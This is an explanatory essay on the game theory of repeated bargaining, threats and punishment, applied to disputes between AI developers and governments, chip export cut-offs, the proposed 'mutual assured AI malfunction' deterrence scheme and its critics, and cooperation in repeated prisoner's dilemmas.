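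The government could instead allow extra compute worth £12 million every quarter for as long as the developer stays. If the quarterly discount factor is 0.9, the remaining installments are always worth £108 million to the developer, which is more than it could gain by leaving. If the extra compute costs the government as much as it benefits the developer, the whole stream costs the government £120 million, which is less than it would lose if the developer left.

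The installments can't have a known end. After the last one, the developer would have nothing more to wait for and would leave, so the government would have no reason to grant it. Expecting that, the developer would leave after the one before, and by the same reasoning the government would grant none of them. A government could undermine a five-year program of exemptions by announcing its final date.

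Concessions may also strengthen the party that receives them. Extra compute would do this if the developer used it to train a model that made leaving more profitable. Schwarz and Sonin show that a stream of payments can still prevent war if each party values every extra unit the same, however much it already has. The payments grow but can level off. In one of their examples, war would bring the aggressor 1 per period if it received no payments, and more as the payments increase. The payments rise towards about 1.62 per period, and at that level war would bring the aggressor exactly as much as the payments do.

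Peace may be impossible if each loss hurts a party more as it gets poorer. In another example, the payments would have to rise without limit, so the weaker country does better to fight at once than to face ever larger demands. A government might refuse to grant even a small exemption for the same reason, if it expected each exemption to make the next demand harder to resist.

But a concession can also weaken the other side's will to continue. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, Gieczewski (2023) models a contest that lasts until one party surrenders. He finds that giving up part of the prize can help a player if this disproportionately reduces the opponent's incentive to fight. For example, a government that exempted medical models from its limits might leave the developer with too little to gain from fighting over the rest.

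### Threats that only risk disaster

An aggressor can't credibly threaten a war that would hurt it too, so if it has no other threat, it can't extract concessions. Schwarz and Sonin show that it can extract them if it is able to take a visible step that might or might not lead to war, which they call brinkmanship.

Suppose each such step has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the aggressor would lose 5 a year. The victim has stopped paying the aggressor 1 a year and will resume only if the aggressor responds. Taking the step gives the aggressor an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 a year, compared with zero for doing nothing and −5 for a certain war. The victim pays because the aggressor would otherwise repeat the step until a war broke out. If the step is risky enough to frighten the victim but safe enough for the aggressor to take, the aggressor can extract almost as much as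 the victim would lose in a war.

Schwarz and Sonin's historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters would have ruined him too, so the French court didn't take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet with small extracts and hints, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

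The same logic applies to harm that a party can inflict a little at a time. A developer that can only leave the country all at once may therefore have less bargaining power than one that can move its research teams abroad one by one.

Brinkmanship can also produce a true cycle. In one equilibrium that Schwarz and Sonin describe, the victim pays half of what a war would cost it, but stops for one month every year. At the end of the month the aggressor takes a step that risks war, and the payments resume. The aggressor acts because otherwise the victim would never pay again, and the victim stops paying for the month because otherwise the aggressor would demand nine tenths of the cost of a war from then on. With a 10 percent risk of war each time, they have only about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Although neither wants a war, they will almost certainly end up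 in one if they never stop.

Schwarz and Sonin acknowledge that the aggressor could obtain concessions without these yearly crises, so their model shows that such a cycle is possible but not why anyone would fall into it. Yared (2010) suggests a reason in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, where only the country making concessions knows how burdensome they are. If it could always escape them by claiming hardship, it would have little reason to make any, so the aggressor has to go to war sometimes to keep the concessions coming, and some of these wars are temporary. Similarly, a regulator that can't tell whether a developer missed a safety deadline because of technical trouble or bad faith may have to punish some honest delays to discourage dishonest ones.

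## What changes when one party can no longer continue

The cycles described so far continue only while both parties can keep making their moves. A developer may not have the money to relocate a third time, or a government may lose the majority it needs to change the rules again. The exchange then stops, and where it stops depends on which options the parties have left.

### Moving power

*Moving power* is the ability to go on moving when the other party must eventually stop. *Theory of Moves* introduces it along with a rule change that lets play continue after it returns to its starting state. The parties can then go round repeatedly, but the weaker one must eventually stop, and it can do so only on its own turn. It has the next move in two of the four states, and it stops at whichever of the two it prefers.

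| Party that can outlast the other | Where the weaker party could stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Developer at home under strict rules (2), or abroad under light rules (1) | Strict rules, developer stays (4, 2) |
| Developer | Government with light rules and the developer at home (3), or strict rules and the developer abroad (1) | Light rules, developer stays (3, 4) |

Whichever party can outlast the other gets its best state, whatever the starting state. The outcome did depend on the starting state when the parties were farsighted and had equal endurance.

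Ranking the outcomes leaves out what each round costs. Suppose the developer can raise £200 million and spends £50 million each round on leaving and coming back, while the government can keep changing the rules for six rounds. After four rounds the developer would run out of money and have to accept strict rules. If it cares only about the final outcome and the money, it should accept them at once and save the £200 million.

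Real parties often don't know which of them is stronger. *Theory of Moves* suggests that if each believes it can hold out longer, they are likely to keep cycling until one proves its strength or both are exhausted. For example, the developer might wrongly believe that an election will force the government to stop after two rounds, and spend £100 million before learning otherwise.

A weaker party may also keep going if, as in Olsen and Sen's model, it earns something while the bargaining continues. If we again treat the ranks as amounts and ignore the cost of relocating, a weaker developer averages 2.5 over a full circle but gets only 2 by stopping under strict rules, so it would put off stopping for as long as it could. A weaker government would stop at once, because it gets 3 under light rules with the developer at home.

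### When greater endurance makes no difference

Moving power is *effective* if each party does better when it has this power than when the other party has it. One change to the licensing example makes it irrelevant. Suppose the developer ranks strict rules at home worst, at 1, and being abroad under light rules 2. One-step responses still go round in the same circle. But a government that outlasted this developer would now force it to stop at being abroad under light rules, which the government ranks only 2. The government does better by stopping first, with light rules and the developer at home, which it ranks 3 and where it would also have had to stop if the developer had moving power.

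*Theory of Moves* finds the same effect in the game Success. If the column player's two worst outcomes trade places, the row player could use moving power only to bring about its own worst outcome, so the row player prefers to stop at a compromise that both players rank 3.

In *Catch-22 and King-of-the-Mountain Games*, Brams and Jones (1999) counted 57 two-by-two games in which no state is best for both parties, and found that moving power is effective in only 16 of them. They call four of these king-of-the-mountain games, in which the parties compete to win and the loser suffers relatively little. The other 12 are catch-22 games, named after Joseph Heller's novel.

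In the working paper that preceded the article, Brams and Jones (1997) described a catch-22 game as one in which, whatever one party chooses, the other's best reply leaves the first party with its worst or second-worst outcome. The original licensing example is such a game, with the developer as the frustrated party. If the developer stays, the government's best reply is to tighten the rules, which gives the developer its second-worst outcome (2). If the developer leaves, the government's best reply is to loosen them, which gives the developer its worst (1). The government is in a better position, because the developer's best reply to light rules is to stay.

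### Egypt and Israel

Egypt and Israel fought five wars between 1948 and 1973. Israel won each one but could not turn its victories into a lasting settlement, and Brams regarded moving power as Egypt's strength in the conflict. *Theory of Moves* adds that the repeated cycling may have exhausted both sides. It also says that the Camp David accords of 1978, which led to a peace treaty the next year, still required considerable pressure from the United States, and it mentions similar outside pressure in South Africa, Northern Ireland and the former Yugoslavia.

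Ofer Israeli traces the accords directly to the war of 1973. Egyptian and Syrian forces advanced impressively in its first phase, and for the first time in the conflict the Arab side avoided total defeat on the battlefield. In this explanation, Egypt's military success mattered more than its endurance.

These explanations are hard to separate, because one war can exhaust both sides, change their view of each other's strength and bring in an outside power. To explain the settlement by moving power, we would also need evidence from before 1978 of which side had it, such as how long each government could have kept paying for its army. Inferring it from the settlement would be circular. Because the United States had to push for the accords, the case doesn't show that two parties can end such a cycle by themselves.

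### Waiting for the other party to move

Endurance can also mean waiting longer than the other party. If both drivers in Chicken stand firm, each wants the other to give way first. In *Theory of Moves*, a party has *order power* if it can determine who moves first from such a state. Some writers use the term *holding power* for a similar ability to wait. Suppose two governments have each stopped exporting something the other needs, and each would rather resume trade on the other's terms than not at all. The one whose stocks last longer can wait for the other to concede.

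Farsighted players also make a victory in Chicken less secure. When one driver gives way, the outcome is (4, 2) in favor of the other. The loser can then stand firm again, which puts both in their worst state. The winner's best reply is to give way, and the loser then gets 4. The winner may therefore do better to offer the compromise, (3, 3), before the loser acts.

A party can pass through the worst state on its way to a better one only if the parties can leave the worst state again. *Theory of Moves* contrasts a severe crisis, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, with a nuclear war, which might leave nobody alive to make the next move. It compares the second kind of state to a black hole. A party that plans this maneuver has to know which kind of state it is entering.

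### Losing one kind of move

A party with plenty of endurance may still lose the ability to make one particular move. In the licensing example, an export ban on equipment and model weights could stop the developer from leaving, and a court could stop the government from tightening the rules. A hostile legislature might refuse to loosen them, and a developer that had sold its data centers at home might not be able to return.

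The next table shows the outcomes when one move at a time is removed. One-step parties reach the same outcome from any starting state. For farsighted parties, the table shows the outcome when play starts with the developer at home under light or strict rules.

| Missing move | One-step parties | Farsighted, starting from light rules | Farsighted, starting from strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never stop | Light, stays (3, 4) | Strict, stays (4, 2) |
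| Developer leaves | Strict, stays (4, 2) | Strict, stays (4, 2) | Strict, stays (4, 2) |
| Government tightens | Light, stays (3, 4) | Light, stays (3, 4) | Light, stays (3, 4) |
| Government loosens | Strict, leaves (1, 3) | Light, stays (3, 4) | Strict, leaves (1, 3) |
| Developer returns | Light, leaves (2, 1) | Strict, stays (4, 2) | Strict, stays (4, 2) |

The cycle ends if any of the four moves becomes impossible. Parties that look only one move ahead continue until they reach the missing move, then stop. If the government can't loosen the rules, it discovers this only after the developer has left, and it ends in its worst state. If the developer can't return, the government loosens the rules after the developer has left, which leaves the developer in its worst state.

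Farsighted parties avoid these mistakes, but they still act differently when one of them can't make a move. If the government can't loosen the rules, it never tightens them, because the developer would then leave for good. If the developer can't return, the government can tighten the rules without driving it away, because the developer knows that the government would loosen them after it left, leaving it stranded abroad.

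The last column shows why a government might need the power to loosen strict rules, even if it hopes never to use it. When every move is available, strict rules hold because the government could loosen them if the developer left. Without that option, the developer leaves, and the government falls from its best state to its worst. A legislature that made strict rules impossible to repeal, hoping to protect them, could therefore drive the developer out. Even while the rules are strict, the government also needs the power to tighten them again after loosening them. Without it, the developer can leave, wait for the government to loosen the rules, and return knowing that they will stay light.

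Repeating the calculation for the two starting states with the developer abroad gives 16 combinations of a starting state and a missing move. A farsighted party gains in none of them by losing one of its own moves. This isn't a general law. Schelling pointed out that in Chicken, a driver may win because they can no longer give way.

The farsighted results also assume that both parties know in advance which move is unavailable. If the government tightens the rules and only then learns that the legislature won't let it loosen them, the developer leaves, even though the government was looking ahead.

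### Acting before the means are gone

A party that expects to lose a move may use it while it still can. Consider again the developer that ranks strict rules at home last, and suppose the government announces that no developer may leave after the end of the month. If the developer stays past that date, the government will tighten the rules and the developer will get its worst outcome, ranked 1. If it leaves now, it will be abroad under light rules, which it ranks 2. It won't come back, because the government could then tighten the rules and it couldn't leave again.

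The developer therefore leaves. The government and the developer both get an outcome they rank 2, although they could have had light rules with the developer at home, which the government ranks 3 and the developer ranks 4. The government would willingly promise to keep the rules light. But once the developer couldn't leave, the government would gain by breaking that promise, and nobody could enforce it. In the original licensing example, the developer would stay, because it prefers strict rules at home to being abroad under light ones.

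States face a similar problem when their relative strength is changing. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1997) considers disputes over things that add to a party's strength. Territory is one example, because a state that gains land may later have a stronger army, and advanced chips may be another.

An example with invented numbers shows how a loss of strength can lead to *preventive action*, in which a party starts a conflict now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. Two states, A and B, are dividing a benefit worth 100 in each of two years. Either can start a confrontation in which each side loses 15 and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. A has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but only a 30 percent chance next year, when B's new data centers will be running.

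If A starts the confrontation now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. If it waits, a confrontation next year would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15, so B will have no reason to offer A more than 15 then. Even if B gave A this year's entire benefit of 100, A would end up with only 115, so it starts the confrontation now.

The confrontation wastes 30, and both sides know it. B can expect only 45 from it. Both would be better off if B gave A 130 of the total 200 and kept 70. But B would have to hand over 30 of the 130 next year, when A could no longer force it to hand over more than 15.

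A gradual decline wouldn't have this effect. If A still had a 50 percent chance of winning next year, it could count on getting 35 then, and B could prevent the confrontation by giving it a little more than 90 this year. In this example, B can do this as long as A's chance next year stays above 40 percent. B could therefore avoid the confrontation by opening only some of its data centers next year, provided A could check that the others remained closed.

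### An experiment with blocked roads

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested how the power to block an opponent affects bargaining. In their trucking game, two players run companies called Acme and Bolt and earn money by getting their trucks to their destinations. The short route includes a one-lane road that they have to share. A player who takes the long route loses 10 cents per trip, so they do best by taking turns on the short one.

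Deutsch and Krauss compared three versions of the game. In one, neither player could block the road. In another, Acme had a gate and could close it to force Bolt to back up. In the third, both players had gates.

According to the abstract of *The Face of Bargaining*, players found it hardest to agree when both had a gate that could block the road and somewhat easier when only one did, but they were able to maximize their payoffs only when neither did. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* reports that the player with the only gate did better than the player without one, but both did better than players who each had a gate, so giving the weaker player a gate left it worse off.

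This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, where the prospect of a counter-move can keep both parties from racing. They need that deterrent only because each would otherwise gain by racing. Players who share a road mainly have to decide who goes first. They don't need gates for that, and if each player can close one, a quarrel over whose turn it is can stop both trucks.

The experiment is also an imperfect test of threats. The players in this version couldn't talk to each other, so a player with a gate could close it but couldn't say under what conditions it would. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when people have the means to harm each other than of the effect of a clear and credible warning. In some later studies threats made outcomes worse, while in others bargainers used them to signal and coordinate, and did better.

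### Cutting off chips

A country that supplies advanced chips can block a rival's route to more computing power, much as Acme could block the road. After a cut-off, the rival can continue with the chips it already has but can't buy more. It can respond by learning to make its own.

Suppose a chip cut-off would cost the buyer £10 billion a year until it could make its own chips, which would take five years and £30 billion. If the supplier cuts it off without warning, the buyer loses £50 billion over those five years and spends another £30 billion on factories. The supplier can't use the same threat again once the buyer makes its own chips, so the threat deters the buyer only while the supplier hasn't carried it out.

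A threat can lose its force even if the supplier never carries it out. If the buyer invests before any cut-off, it spends £30 billion but avoids the total loss of £80 billion. Leaving aside other benefits of the factories, the investment is worth making if the buyer thinks the chance of a later cut-off is above 37.5 percent. Frequent threats may push the buyer's estimate above that level.

Once the buyer starts building factories, the supplier is in the same position as State A, because its leverage will run out. It may impose the cut-off early, while it still hurts, even if the buyer was building only to protect itself. The buyer's precaution would then cause the cut-off it was meant to guard against. The supplier could try to prevent this by guaranteeing deliveries, but the buyer would have to believe the guarantee after already hearing the threats.

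### Deterrence by sabotage

In the 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to disable rival AI projects. Their concern was superintelligence, AI that can perform thousands of tasks as well as humans or, in some cases, far better. The only state to have it might dominate all the others, terrorists might misuse it, or its makers might lose control of it.

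Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging AI infrastructure. If every state expects this response, none should make the attempt. They compare this to *mutual assured destruction*, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

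In the graph model's terms, sabotage is a sanction. It passes the sequential test only if the saboteur prefers the conflict that may follow to letting the rival succeed. The proposal assumes this preference, because a state would fear for its survival if a rival had vastly more powerful AI or lost control of it.

Michael Mazarr rejects this part of the proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, had already argued that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack.

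Mazarr also thinks that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking. If so, the rivals would lose their sanction just when they needed it most, so they would have to act earlier, when they knew less about how close the project was to success. Each side would then be close to paranoid about the other, and a false alarm could start a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since published a response to critics. The original wording already allows one answer to Mazarr's point about targets, because a state that only wants to delay a single project may not have to destroy hundreds of sites. But if the damage from limited sabotage is temporary, the rival can rebuild and try again.

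Suppose completing a project is worth £80 billion to a state, each attempt costs £10 billion, and a rival state's sabotage stops four attempts out of five. Each attempt then brings in an average of 0.2 × 80 = £16 billion, more than it costs, so the state rebuilds after every failure. The two states repeat the cycle of racing, sabotage and rebuilding until an attempt succeeds, which takes five attempts on average. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 87.5 percent of the time to make even the first attempt a bad investment. Retaliation would add to the saboteur's costs in every round.

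Mazarr also disagrees with the MAIM proposal about how quickly an AI lead could become decisive. MAIM is meant for a sudden bid for dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and thinks that many of its advantages will take years to become usable because people still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. If Mazarr is right, the decline in the example with states A and B is gradual rather than steep, so a state that falls behind this year can still respond next year and has much less reason to strike now.

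He concedes that beliefs matter at least as much as the facts. Two governments that expected a sudden breakthrough might act on that expectation even if progress turned out to be gradual. When he wrote, he saw little sign of such thinking in either country. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a slower competition in which the spread of AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model.

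Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence about other countries' programs and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI facilities and by protecting the rest of society against attacks that use AI.

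Mazarr argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War. Deterrence worked because each superpower knew that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. MAIM instead requires both sides to remain vulnerable to a first strike. The two countries trust each other so little that Mazarr doesn't expect promises of restraint to be enough by themselves, so he puts more weight on resilience.

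Resilience could still be dangerous while a country is building it. A government that relies on sabotage to stop a rival from dominating it loses some of that protection with each data center the rival moves underground. It may be tempted to strike before the work is finished, as State A was before B's data centers opened. The danger would be smaller if both countries strengthened their defenses at a similar pace, and smaller still if they finished before either believed a decisive lead was close.

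## Whether repeated dealings can replace enforcement

Rivals that expect to deal with each other for years can punish a breach by refusing to cooperate afterwards, without attacking anybody's data centers. Whether this is enough depends on how much a cheat gains today and how much it loses later, so the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma have to be amounts, not just ranks. Suppose two rivals have agreed to hold back from building more powerful AI systems, and each month either can race instead.

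| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Race** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

### Punishment that never ends

The harshest response is to hold back until somebody races and then race forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the Grim Strategy. Even the party that broke the agreement then keeps racing, because holding back alone would give it a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

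A party that keeps the agreement gets 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today if d is its monthly discount factor. A party that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. This is a numerical example of Telser's rule, since the cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later month.

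The condition is much stricter if the other party notices a breach late. If a breach stays hidden for six months, the party that breaches gets 5 in each of those months before the punishment starts, so d has to be at least 0.89.

The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the dealings end. If a party cares about next month as much as this one but sees a 60 percent chance that the contest will be over by then, its discount factor is 0.4 and it races. The temptation to race is even greater if whoever is ahead at the end keeps the lead for good. Repeated dealings therefore offer little protection when both parties expect a decisive breakthrough soon.

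### What the folk theorem leaves open

In this game, either party can guarantee itself 1 a month by racing. If both parties are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1. Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses the version in which the threats must also be credible.

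These outcomes include a cycle as well as steady restraint. Suppose two parties take turns, with one racing in odd months and the other in even months, and both race forever if either departs from the schedule. Each party alternates between getting 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 a month. If the party due to hold back this month races instead, it gets 1 this month and every month after. Waiting for its turn is worth the same as getting 5d/(1 + d) every month, which is at least 1 if d is at least 1/4.

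Parties with a discount factor between 1/4 and 1/2 can therefore sustain this alternation but not steady restraint. A party that breaks the alternation gains only 1 and gives up a payoff of 5 the next month, while one that breaks steady restraint gains 2 and gives up a payoff of 3.

The parties could also hold back for three months, race for one and then repeat the cycle. This also averages 2.5, and neither party gains by departing from it if d is at least about 0.64. In the racing month, a party that held back alone would get nothing. In the other months, a breach would lead to permanent racing instead of one month of racing in every four.

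*Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) showed that equilibrium puts virtually no limits on what we might observe over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. If two governments spent five years alternating between restraint and racing, we couldn't tell from that record alone whether their agreement kept failing or the alternation was itself the arrangement. The folk theorem also doesn't explain how the parties come to expect the same pattern. Since many patterns are possible, they still have to bargain over which one to follow.

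### How tit for tat turns a mistake into a cycle

Permanent punishment makes no allowance for accidents. A milder strategy is *tit for tat*, which holds back in the first month and then copies the other party's last move. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes its success in computer tournaments. If both parties follow it and neither makes a mistake, they hold back forever. Suppose that in the second month party A races by mistake, perhaps because a subsidiary exceeds a compute limit without telling anyone.

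| Month | Party A | Party B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | (3, 3) |
| 2 | Races by mistake | Holds back | (5, 0) |
| 3 | Holds back | Races | (0, 5) |
| 4 | Races | Holds back | (5, 0) |
| 5 | Holds back | Races | (0, 5) |

B retaliates for the mistake, A retaliates in response, and they continue in turn. Each averages 2.5 instead of 3, and each can truthfully say it is only responding to the other.

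Only another mistake can end this cycle, and it may make things worse. If the party due to race holds back by mistake, both return to restraint. If the party due to hold back races by mistake, both race until one of them makes another mistake. When both kinds of mistake are rare and equally likely, the parties both hold back a quarter of the time, alternate half the time and both race a quarter of the time. Their average payoff is then 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25.

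This average stays the same however rare mistakes are, because when they are rarer, it also takes longer for a later mistake to repair the damage from an earlier one. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat performs drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare. In an agreement on AI, accidental breaches seem more likely than accidental restraint. If every mistake is a breach, the second badly timed one leaves the parties racing for good.

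A patient party wouldn't want to retaliate as tit for tat requires. With d at 0.9, B's retaliation in month 3 starts a run of 5, 0, 5, 0 that is worth as much to B as a steady 2.63 a month. If B ignored the mistake, A would go on holding back and B would get 3 a month. Retaliation is better for B only if d is below 2/3, but then A would also gain by racing on purpose. Tit for tat therefore both deters a breach and gives the victim a reason to retaliate only when d is exactly 2/3.

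People seem to use strategies like tit for tat anyway. Many players appeared to do so in an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, where the game sometimes changed players' intended actions at random. *It's Payback time* reanalyzes these data and proposes a similar strategy, Payback, that players would have reason to stick to. Payback accounts for most of the evidence previously credited to tit for tat.

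### Forgiveness and contrition

A party can end a cycle of retaliation by sometimes letting a breach pass. Suppose both parties forgive each breach with probability 1/3 and otherwise retaliate. A single mistake then leads to an average of two retaliations before both return to restraint.

A party that forgives too often gives its rival a reason to race. If the party forgives with probability g, a rival that always races gets 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no more than the 3 a month it would get from steady restraint as long as g is at most 1/2. A rival that races every other month sets a stricter limit. It gets 5 when it races, and the next month it holds back and gets 3 if forgiven and 0 if not. Its expected total over two months is 5 + 3g, which exceeds the 6 from steady restraint unless g is at most 1/3.

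The limit of one third applies to a rival that cares equally about every month. A less patient rival minds the retaliation less, and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3d). With d at 0.9, the party can forgive only about 26 percent of breaches, and with d at 2/3, it can't forgive any. A party that doesn't know how patient its rival is should therefore stay well below one third.

Molander reached the same general conclusion, that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage without exposing a party to exploitation. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 finding that tit for tat isn't the final winner when strategies compete and errors occur. A more generous strategy won. According to Discover, generous players needed help from less generous ones, which later disappeared, and Sigmund warned against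 treating such a happy ending as usual. In a population full of cheats, somebody has to make cheating unprofitable before generosity can succeed.

Under *contrition*, a party that has raced by accident accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the example, A would hold back in month 3 while B raced, and both would hold back from month 4, ending the quarrel. Each party would get 5 in one of the two months and 0 in the other, for a total of 5 instead of 6.

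A third strategy, Pavlov, changes course whenever its last payoff was low. A's mistake gives A 5 and B 0, so A keeps racing and B starts to race. Both then get 1, so both change course and hold back again. Recovery takes no longer than with contrition, but both parties race in month 3 instead of only B. Against a rival that always races, Pavlov holds back every other month, so the rival gets 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, as much as the rival would get from honest restraint.

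*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares these three approaches through tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit for tat is highly effective against players that haven't adapted to errors. If the other players have adapted, contrite tit for tat restores cooperation even faster.

The errors in that comparison are mistakes in carrying out a choice, and the party that makes one can know it did. Contrition doesn't help if B wrongly believes that A committed a breach. A has nothing to be contrite about, so it treats B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Forgiveness is therefore the safer remedy in a dispute over whether a secret training run took place, because it works even if the parties disagree about who started the quarrel.

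### Why parties cancel punishments

Parties can also agree to drop a punishment. Under the Grim Strategy, a breach leaves both with 1 a month forever, although both could have 3 by resuming the agreement. Either could propose overlooking the breach, and the other would gain by accepting. Farrell and Maskin find it implausible that players who believe cooperation is possible would give it up forever because one of them cheated once.

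But a party that expects a pardon has less reason to behave. If the pardon comes at once, a cheat gets 5 and then 3 a month, which is 2 more than by complying. If it comes after one month of racing, the cheat gets 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 3. The totals are equal, but the 5 comes first, so any party that discounts the future still gains by cheating. Two months of racing would deter a party with d above 0.62, but when the second month began, both parties would still be better off cancelling it.

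Parties that always renegotiate can alternate between agreement and collapse, even if nobody makes a mistake. In an invented contest with a known last year, two parties value every year equally. Each gets 6 in a year when both hold back. If one leads the industry and the other follows, the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 1, and neither can gain by changing course alone. If one leads while the other holds back, the leader gets 7.5 and the other gets −3. Every other combination gives both nothing.

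In the last year, neither party can be punished later, so restraint fails. One party leads and the other follows, and a coin toss can decide which, for an average of 2.5 each. In the year before, both can hold back, because a party that cheats will have to follow in the last year. It would gain 1.5 that year and lose 1.5 the next, so it has no reason to cheat. Its rival wouldn't agree to cancel the punishment, because the punishment lets the rival lead.

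Holding back and then tossing the coin is worth 8.5 to each party over the last two years. As a result, they cannot punish cheating in the year before. The harshest punishment would make the cheat follow in both remaining years, but the other party would get only 8 by leading twice, so both would rather cancel the punishment and return to the plan worth 8.5. Restraint therefore fails in the third year from the end, and one party leads. Restraint works in the fourth year from the end because the parties can again threaten a cheat with having to follow the next year. Further back, they hold back every second year.

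### Punishments that the victim wants to keep

The threat of having to follow survived renegotiation because it benefited one of the parties. A punishment in the prisoner's dilemma can survive for the same reason. Suppose that after a breach, the offender has to hold back for a month while the victim races, and then both hold back again. The victim gets 5 in that month instead of 3, so it has no reason to pardon the offender.

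A breach brings in 5 and then 0, compared with 3 and 3 for complying, so the parties are deterred if 5 ≤ 3 + 3d, which means that d must be at least 2/3. An offender must also be willing to accept the punishment. It could refuse to hold back and get 1 instead of 0, but the month of punishment would then start again and delay the return to 3. It accepts if 3d is at least 1, so any d that deters the breach is also high enough to make the offender accept the punishment.

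A contrite party does this after a mistake. Contrition therefore stops the echo of retaliation and also gives the victim a punishment it wants to carry out.

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. The possibility of renegotiation thus rules out the Grim Strategy, but patient players can still achieve every payoff they could have achieved with it.

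Farrell and Maskin extended the analysis to other two-player games. They call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never prescribes a continuation, even as a punishment, that is worse for both players than another continuation it prescribes. Patient players can keep a deal through such an equilibrium if each can be punished in a way that leaves the offender worse off than under the deal, even if the offender resists, and the other player at least as well off.

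That is hard to arrange when the deal is lopsided. The player with the large share must earn at least that much while punishing, and the other player must end up with even less than its small share. Farrell and Maskin illustrate this with two firms that divide a monopoly profit. For the deal to survive renegotiation, each firm needs more than one ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third if they compete by setting prices.

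In a version of rock-paper-scissors where both players get nothing if they make the same choice, no cooperation survives renegotiation. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning, but the only renegotiation-proof payoffs are the 1/3 each they would get by choosing at random.

An agreement between a leading AI developer and a distant follower could have the same weakness as a lopsided cartel. If the follower gets little from the agreement, the leader may be unable to punish it without also hurting itself, and both will then want to drop the punishment.

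Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an incorrect step in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The month of punishment in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on that step, since we can check it directly. Economists also disagree about how to model renegotiation. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposals to change course are part of the game, so the players can deter one another from making them. A government may be deterred in this way from offering a cheat an early pardon if its allies would lose trust in it for doing so.

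### Whether people accept punishment

All these repairs require offenders to accept punishment without retaliating. Economists have used *public good games* to test whether people do this. In a typical version, four players each have 20 tokens, and every token put into a common pot gives 0.4 tokens to each player. The group receives 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so every player earns the most by contributing nothing. Many experiments have found that players contribute more if they can pay to reduce the earnings of those who don't contribute.

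Most of these experiments didn't let punished players retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008) allowed retaliation in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, and cooperators became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, compared groups whose members stayed together with groups whose members kept changing. In both, contributions fell over time and players wasted money on confrontations. A continuing relationship didn't by itself keep cooperation from breaking down, which is some evidence against the idea that repeated dealings can replace an enforcer.

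An experiment that gives players only one chance to retaliate can't show whether a feud would continue. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) therefore let the players' actions determine the number of punishment stages, with few restrictions on who could punish whom and when. Players recognized the danger of a feud and chose strategies that prevented one. This fits the graph model's account of restraint, in which players hold back from a first move because they expect a reply. But expecting a reply can deter justified punishment as well as unjustified attacks.

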